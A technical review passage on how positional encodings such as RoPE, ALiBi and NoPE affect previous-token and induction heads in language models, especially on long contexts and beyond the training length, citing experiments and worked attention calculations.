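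*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports five induction heads in a 114-million-parameter language model with latent attention and 24 layers of eight heads. All five are in layer 12. The strongest previous-token heads are in layers 2, 3 and 10, with scores of 0.95 to 0.97. Only 16 of each head's 64 dimensions rotate, which is evidently enough for a sharp previous-token head.

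They suggest that the shared compressed vector pushes induction heads into a single layer, since Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several. The evidence is slight because it comes from one small model trained once, with no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, measured on 50 short passages from simple children's stories. Such passages contain few exact repeats, so weaker induction heads in other layers could easily have been missed.

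S and colleagues also trained probes to predict which sixteenth of the sequence a token came from. At layer 12, the probe was right 22% of the time on the compressed vector and 37% on the residual stream, compared with about 6% for guessing. The compressed vector therefore still carries some positional information, although they describe it as having none. Some of this information probably comes from the causal mask, as it does in NoPE models.

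## Whether the circuit works late in the context and beyond the training length

Distance-based encodings keep the previous-token head working late in the context, where absolute position vectors that are unrelated to one another can leave it poorly trained. Beyond the training length, however, small models with RoPE have lost the ability to do induction almost as quickly as models with absolute vectors.

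Three things can go wrong on long inputs. The model may have had too little training at late positions, a position or distance may never have occurred in training, or a growing number of other tokens may draw attention away from the correct token. Most experiments measure only accuracy, so they don't show which of these happened or which head it affected.

### Attention thinned by competing tokens

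A previous-token head can weaken simply because the context grows, even if its weights stay the same and every position and distance appeared in training. If the preceding token's logit is 8 higher than those of the other tokens, which are all equal, that token gets 96% of the attention among 128 tokens but only 74% among 1,024. To stay at 96%, the gap would have to grow by about 0.7 with every doubling of the context. Training only on short sequences does not require the model to learn the larger gap.

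The loss compounds in the second layer, because a previous-token head with 74% of its weight in the right place leaves a mark at only 74% of full strength. Suppose a full-strength mark would give the induction head a lead of 8 too, and that the pair A B stands near the end of the context:

| Tokens in context | Previous-token head's weight on A | Induction head's weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96% | 94% |
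| 1,024 | 74% | 27% |
| 4,096 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 15% | 0.02% |

If the pair is near the beginning of the context, the previous-token head has few other tokens to attend to at B, so it writes a strong signal there. Only the induction head's attention is then diluted, and it still places close to 74% of its weight on B among 1,024 tokens.

ALiBi largely protects the previous-token head because its penalty removes distant competitors. The other encodings lack this protection, so their heads need larger leads in attention score. Training on long texts can evidently produce such leads. Gemma-7B's strongest previous-token head gives the previous token an average of 0.904 of its attention on texts of 6,000 tokens, which would require a lead of about 10 if all the competing tokens had equal scores.

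### Late positions inside the training length

Wang and Sato base their criticism of absolute vectors on a theorem from *Birth of a Transformer*. It gives the strength $c_t$ of the association between position $t$ and the position before it after one step of gradient descent:

$$c_t \approx C\,\pi_{t-1}\,\frac{t-1}{t^2}$$

Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the probability that the trigger token first occurs at position $t-1$, and $C$ collects factors that don't depend on $t$. The formula omits a term that is negligible when the vocabulary is large. The theorem assumes nearly orthogonal random embeddings and a single gradient step on each of the three trained matrices, taken in turn.

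The last factor comes from the softmax and is close to $1/t$ at late positions. An untrained first-layer head gives each of $t$ tokens a weight of $1/t$, and a small increase in one token's logit raises its weight in proportion to this factor, which is 0.09 at position 10 and 0.005 at position 200. A head with any encoding has the same weak gradient at position 200 if its attention starts out uniform. But with unrelated absolute vectors, position 200 has its own association, which must be learned from that weak gradient alone.

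The probability $\pi_{t-1}$ depends on the data and can matter more. If each token has a 2% chance of being the trigger, the first trigger is about 46 times less likely to occur at position 199 than at position 9. So the late associations are weak partly because the training sequences rarely require them.

Wang and Sato prove a corresponding result for their simplified relative encoding. In this encoding, the association with "one place back" sums contributions from all positions, so it is equally strong at every position. The encoding is neither RoPE nor ALiBi, but the same advantage should hold for any encoding that shares parameters across positions.

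They tested the prediction by training both kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens and checking whether the first layer's key matrix associated each position most strongly with the one before it. The absolute model failed at most positions beyond 128. The relative model had stored over 90% of its associations, but these link tokens to a distance rather than positions to previous positions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

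The theorem predicts a gradual decline, not a break halfway through the sequence. But the test only identifies the strongest association, so a gradual decline would look sudden at the point where the correct association drops below the noise.

If the trigger has already occurred early in the sequence, the induction head can use the mark from that occurrence. The absolute model goes wrong only when the trigger first occurs after position 128. Wang and Sato call this case contrived, but it isn't so rare in ordinary text, since a long document can introduce a new name at any point.

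An analysis of a single gradient step also covers only the start of learning. Once the circuit works at early positions, the gradients from those positions shrink, and longer training may let the late positions catch up.

### Tokens the head has not learned

The relative model has a weakness of its own, since its previous-token head may fail on tokens that never occurred in training.

Attention patterns in large RoPE models suggest that this is not a general problem. Cheng and colleagues gave their three models 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, each token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and examined the heads that attend at a fixed distance. Average attention at that distance was generally at least as high as on real text, and most heads kept more than half of their original weight.

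This answers only part of the objection, because the tokens had trained embeddings and only their order was random. A token with an untrained embedding would be a harder test, and the outcome might differ between models. Qwen2.5's large key biases should give even an untrained token nearly the right key, but in Gemma and Llama3 an untrained embedding might lack the shared component that their heads rely on.

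### Moving a text to later positions

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moved the same text to later positions by adding a constant to all position indices in 33 public language models. Twelve of the models use learned absolute vectors, five use ALiBi and 16 use RoPE. Each model answered 3,000 questions, which included copying lists of words and looking up the value for a key. The shifted positions stayed within the range each model had seen in training.

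Shifting every position by 256 lowered accuracy by 13 to 52 percentage points in the models with absolute encodings. In 32-bit arithmetic, only 40 of 948,000 answers from the ALiBi and RoPE models changed across all the shifts. This follows from the formulas for these two encodings, because adding a constant to every position leaves all distances unchanged. The result therefore isn't evidence that these encodings work on longer inputs.

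The absolute models' losses are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues inspected attention logits in eight of the models. In the four absolute ones, the largest change in the first layer was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest logit. Previous-token heads may still have kept working, because that is the largest change anywhere in the layer, and part of it may be an amount added equally to every key's logit, which does not affect the softmax output. Gibson found that the positional kernels of GPT-2's first-layer heads mostly keep their shape from one position to another, which also suggests that previous-token heads kept working.

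The missing first position is another possible cause. After the shift, no token occupies the position where the text normally begins in these models, and many heads attend to that first token when no other token is relevant. Shifting every token except the first would show how much of the loss comes from this.

ALiBi has a numerical problem at late positions. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in bfloat16, the BLOOM models lost up to 3 percentage points at a shift of 256 and 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024. BLOOM adds the slope times the key's absolute position to each logit. This is equivalent to the usual distance penalty in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 the rounding errors grow with the position.

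Rounding ALiBi's biases to bfloat16 should directly affect previous-token heads. In a 16-head BLOOM model, the steepest slope is 0.71, which gives a bias of about 724 at position 1,024. Around that value, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so five or six neighbouring tokens receive the same bias. The head then loses the preference for nearby tokens that ALiBi is supposed to provide. The same problem should occur in ordinary text beyond position 1,000, unless the software computes the distance before multiplying it by the slope.

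### Induction on longer sequences

In an early test of unseen lengths, from 2023, models with two layers of eight heads learned an induction task with 16 symbols on sequences of 256 tokens. The table gives their percentage accuracy on longer sequences. The xPos encoding is a variant of RoPE designed for longer inputs.

| Encoding | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
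| Absolute | 100.0 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| RoPE | 100.0 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| xPos | 100.0 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

Guessing would give about 6%. RoPE's lead at 512 tokens may be partly due to longer training, since the RoPE model trained for about 410,000 steps, twice as many as the model with absolute positional encoding. A state-space model, which has no attention, solved the task perfectly on sequences of over a million tokens, so the task can still be solved at long lengths.

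After about 205,000 steps, the absolute model scored perfectly at 256 tokens, with no sign of the failure beyond position 128 that Wang and Sato found. It had as many parameters as the RoPE model, so it presumably used fixed sinusoidal vectors, which let a head learn a single shift that works at all positions.

Nobody inspected the heads in this test, and at least two explanations fit RoPE's decline. One is that RoPE's slow pairs reach angles they never reached in training. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token contributes at least 0.97 of its full value to a match within 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it contributes −0.58 of that value, so a matching token scores lower than an unrelated one. This would impair the induction head, which relies on slow pairs, but not the previous-token head, which always attends at distance 1.

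Dilution could cause a similar decline. With a lead of 6 in both layers and a pair near the end of the sequence, B gets 13% of the induction head's attention among 256 tokens. The remaining attention averages about 5% for each of the 16 symbols, so the answer is still right. Among 1,024 tokens, B gets 0.5%, which is less than the random variation between symbols. Accuracy would fall steeply after 256 tokens under either explanation, so measuring accuracy at each length isn't enough to tell them apart.

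Kazemnejad and colleagues compared more encodings, but their tasks do not isolate induction. Among the explicit encodings, T5's learned biases usually generalized best, followed by ALiBi, while absolute vectors and RoPE did poorly. NoPE matched or exceeded T5's biases. The researchers also note that RoPE behaved more like absolute vectors than like the other relative encodings.

The ranking makes sense if unseen inputs to the attention formula are the main problem. T5 gives all distances beyond a limit the same bias, so a longer sequence contains no new values. ALiBi's bias continues along the same straight line as distance grows, and NoPE has no explicit positions or distances that could be new. RoPE's slowly rotating pairs, however, reach angles not seen in training. But this comparison also measured only accuracy, and NoPE's success on these tasks has not carried over to language modelling,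 where perplexity still rises beyond the training length. Computing T5's biases can also make a model almost half as fast as one with absolute vectors.

### How long the training sequences must be

A model may also fail on long inputs because its training sequences were too short to determine what it should do. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analysed transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding. They proved that if two such transformers agree on every sequence up to some length $C$, they agree on all longer sequences. The length $C$ depends on the size of the models, the number of symbols and the precision.

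The proof uses the fact that a model with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations and never returns to one it has left. Training sequences must be long enough to pass through all of them. With $s$ symbols, sequences only slightly longer than $C$ may require on the order of $s^C$ examples, because few sequences of that length reach the last situation. Lengthening the sequences to about $sC$ cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of at least $s^C/2$.

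One of their experiments used a form of induction in which the model had to indicate, at each token, which symbols had already followed the current one. Seven symbols make 49 possible pairs, and a random sequence needs roughly 220 tokens to include them all. A model trained on much shorter sequences is rarely trained on the later stages of the task.

Henry and colleagues tested their models at five times the training length. Tasks with more symbols needed more and longer training sequences, and lengthening the sequences often helped more than adding more of them. The researchers measured accuracy and did not look for previous-token or induction heads.

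The theorem's constants are too large at ordinary precision to give usable numbers. The theorem also leaves out positional encodings, except in an extension to heads that attend only to a short window. Such windows increase the required length, because the model can also distinguish the order of the most recent tokens. The result still matters when comparing encodings, because if every training sequence has the same short length, a failure on longer ones may come from the data rather than the encoding.

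### When the text repeats itself

An induction head can also fail even when the previous-token head works perfectly. Suppose a model has to copy 300 repetitions of the letter b and then stop. In the original, 299 of the tokens that follow a b are another b, and one is the end marker. The previous-token head marks all 300 as "preceded by b", so the induction head attends to them equally and predicts b almost every time. Matching on several preceding tokens doesn't help in the middle of a run longer than the match.

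According to *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a two-layer construction by Jelassi and colleagues (2024) can copy very long texts by matching on several preceding tokens, provided that no such group of tokens occurs twice. Guo and colleagues studied copying without that condition and found that large language models that copied random letters almost perfectly often failed on repeated letters. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters.

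They then trained six-layer models on sources of up to 2,000 letters, many of them repetitive. A copy counted as correct only if the model predicted every letter and the end marker when given the correct preceding text. Near 2,000 letters, still within the training length, average accuracy on sources made of a single repeated letter was below 26% with NoPE, RoPE, ALiBi, sinusoidal vectors and a version of ALiBi that cuts off distant tokens. RoPE averaged 25.7%, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points across three seeds, so individual runs differed widely.

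Guo and colleagues solved the problem with an unusual encoding that rotates the values instead of the queries and keys. Each first-layer head can then attend to a delimiter and write the distance to it as a remainder after division by 5, 7, 11 or 13. Together, the four remainders identify every distance below 5,005, the product of the four divisors. A second-layer head uses them to find the corresponding place in the source.

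The two-layer model with this encoding copied perfectly up to 2,000 letters, and 98% to 99.8% of its copies were correct from there to 5,000. Accuracy on random and moderately repetitive texts collapsed just beyond 5,005. Guo and colleagues did not inspect the heads, but the location of the collapse is strong evidence that the model used the remainders to follow positions, much like GPT-2's pointer route, instead of matching preceding tokens. With the same rotations applied to queries and keys, accuracy at 2,000 letters was 0%.

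Some models provably can't count a long enough run of tokens. The proof covers NoPE and encodings whose bias becomes constant beyond some distance, and it assumes that the hardware adds softmax terms one by one, rounding after each addition. With eight significant binary digits, for example, a sum of ones stops growing at 256 because 257 rounds back down, so further tokens in the run don't change it.

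This is unlikely to explain errors on 300 letters. Software usually adds up softmax terms in 32-bit numbers, where the same count would not stop until about 16.8 million. An induction head that matches on content would fail much earlier because it cannot choose among identical marks.

### Stretching RoPE or removing it

Engineers often extend a RoPE model to longer contexts by slowing its rotations, so that the new distances produce angles that occurred in training. Position interpolation divides every frequency by $s$, the factor by which the context grows. YaRN and NTK-aware scaling leave the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions almost unchanged and mainly slow the others.

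Gelberg and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed RoPE from every layer of a half-billion-parameter model after training it on 14 billion tokens. They then trained it on 2 billion more tokens at the original context length. The final model matched the perplexity of one that had kept RoPE throughout and did better than one trained without positional encoding from the start.

They then tested retrieval at twice the training length, without any training on longer texts. The models had to find facts hidden in a long text, and the table gives their success rates in per cent:

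| Model | Several keys asked for | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Layers with and without RoPE | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| RoPE removed after 14 billion tokens | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

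Removing RoPE gave the best result in every column, but the model still failed more than half the time. ALiBi's poor scores are consistent with its distance penalty. Even at a slope of 1/256, the shallowest in an eight-head model, the penalty subtracts almost 16 from the attention logit of a fact 4,000 tokens back. It can keep the previous-token head's attention from being diluted while also preventing the induction head from attending to distant matches.

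The method also worked on models that others had trained. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model with a context of 2,048 tokens, regained over 95% of its original performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of training without RoPE. It scored 75% on a test of finding one hidden fact, compared with 48% with YaRN. The gains were smaller in Llama2-7B, which averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 with the best scaling method.

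Once the rotations are removed, a first-layer head can no longer distinguish two copies of the same token, so a previous-token head there stops working. If the model still performs induction after retraining, it must identify the preceding token in another way, probably in a later layer and with the help of the causal mask. The retraining took a few billion tokens, about as many as the Pythia models needed to form the circuit originally. Nobody has investigated whether a new previous-token head forms during this retraining, but measuring previous-token scores throughout it would show this.

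Some models use positional encoding in only some of their layers. The mixed model in the table combines RoPE layers that attend to a short window with layers that have no encoding and attend to the whole context. In this test it did no better than plain NoPE, although its design suits both halves of the induction circuit well. A previous-token head needs fast rotation and only a short window, while an induction head needs to match content at any distance.

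Meta's Llama 4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, omit RoPE from every fourth layer to improve performance on long contexts. Llama 4 also scales up the attention logits in those layers as the context grows, which counteracts the dilution of attention across more tokens.

### Which of the two heads fails

Position interpolation should damage the previous-token head directly. In the ideal RoPE head, each pair contributes $\cos(\theta\Delta - \theta)$ to the logit, where $\theta$ is its frequency. Dividing only the rotation by $s$ gives

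$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta\Delta}{s} - \theta\right) = \cos\!\left(\frac{\theta}{s}(\Delta - s)\right)$$

The previous-token head's attention peak moves from distance 1 to distance $s$. When the context doubles, the head attends to the token two places back, so the induction head matches against information from the wrong token.

YaRN slows the slowest pairs as much as interpolation does but leaves the fast ones unchanged, so the previous-token head should still work. That would explain why YaRN sometimes retrieves facts where interpolation fails completely. Unmodified RoPE also leaves the previous-token head intact but scores zero, which suggests that the heads that match content are failing.

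Gelberg and colleagues inspected one head that attends by position and one that attends by content in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with YaRN set to double the context. The positional head's average attention pattern stayed almost the same, but the content head's attention shifted substantially among the tokens around the hidden fact. The size of the effect depends on distance. For a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.001 radians per token, halving the frequency changes the cosine at 3,000 tokens from −0.99 to 0.07, but makes almost no difference at 10 tokens. The comparison of the two heads is the most direct evidence that the induction head is the more fragile half of the circuit in RoPE models. However, it covers only two heads in one small model, and they did not test whether the content head was an induction head.

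A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They kept the first part of a prompt at its usual positions and shifted only the final question to later ones. Distances within each part stayed the same, so previous-token heads should have been disturbed only at the boundary. Heads that attend from the question to the earlier part had to do so over a longer distance. A gap of 64 positions lowered accuracy by up to 44 percentage points, and the changes were significant in nearly all the RoPE and ALiBi models. However, the boundary is where the question starts, so a disturbed previous-token head there could account for some of the loss.

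Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added an output head that points to an earlier token and copies it. This head compares the current state with the states at all earlier positions, without rotation or any other positional encoding. To continue A B ... A, it has to point to B. It can therefore do the induction head's job, the second half of the circuit, without depending on position, if the state at B contains a record of the A before it.

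They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Attention in the rest of the model | Without the copy head | With the copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Whole context in every layer | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Mixture of whole-context and short-window layers | 58.2% | 83.6% |
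| Window of 256 tokens in every layer | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The last row is the most informative. That model's previous-token head can attend to at most 256 tokens and never encounters a distance it didn't see in training, however long the text is. Combined with a copy head that ignores position, it allowed almost perfect retrieval at 16 times the training length. When the other layers attended to the whole context, the same copy head helped little, presumably because the states it compared had already deteriorated.

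The retrieval test is easier than induction in ordinary text because a single number in neutral filler has few serious competitors. Godey and Artzi report that models with a copy head rely on fewer induction heads elsewhere, but the retrieval test measured only accuracy.

A better test of the circuit would use a repeated random sequence and record the previous-token and prefix-matching scores at every position, both within and beyond the training length. Moving a single pair A B within a text of fixed length would help separate the causes. When the pair comes early, the previous-token head has few other tokens to attend to, but B is far from the final A. A late pair reverses both conditions.

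A more decisive experiment would force the previous-token head to attend exactly one token back on long texts, as Scherlis did on texts of ordinary length. If induction recovered, the previous-token head was causing the failure. If it did not, the experimenter could restore the induction head's logits to their short-distance values while leaving all the competing tokens in place. Recovery would then suggest that unfamiliar distances were the cause, and continued failure would suggest dilution.
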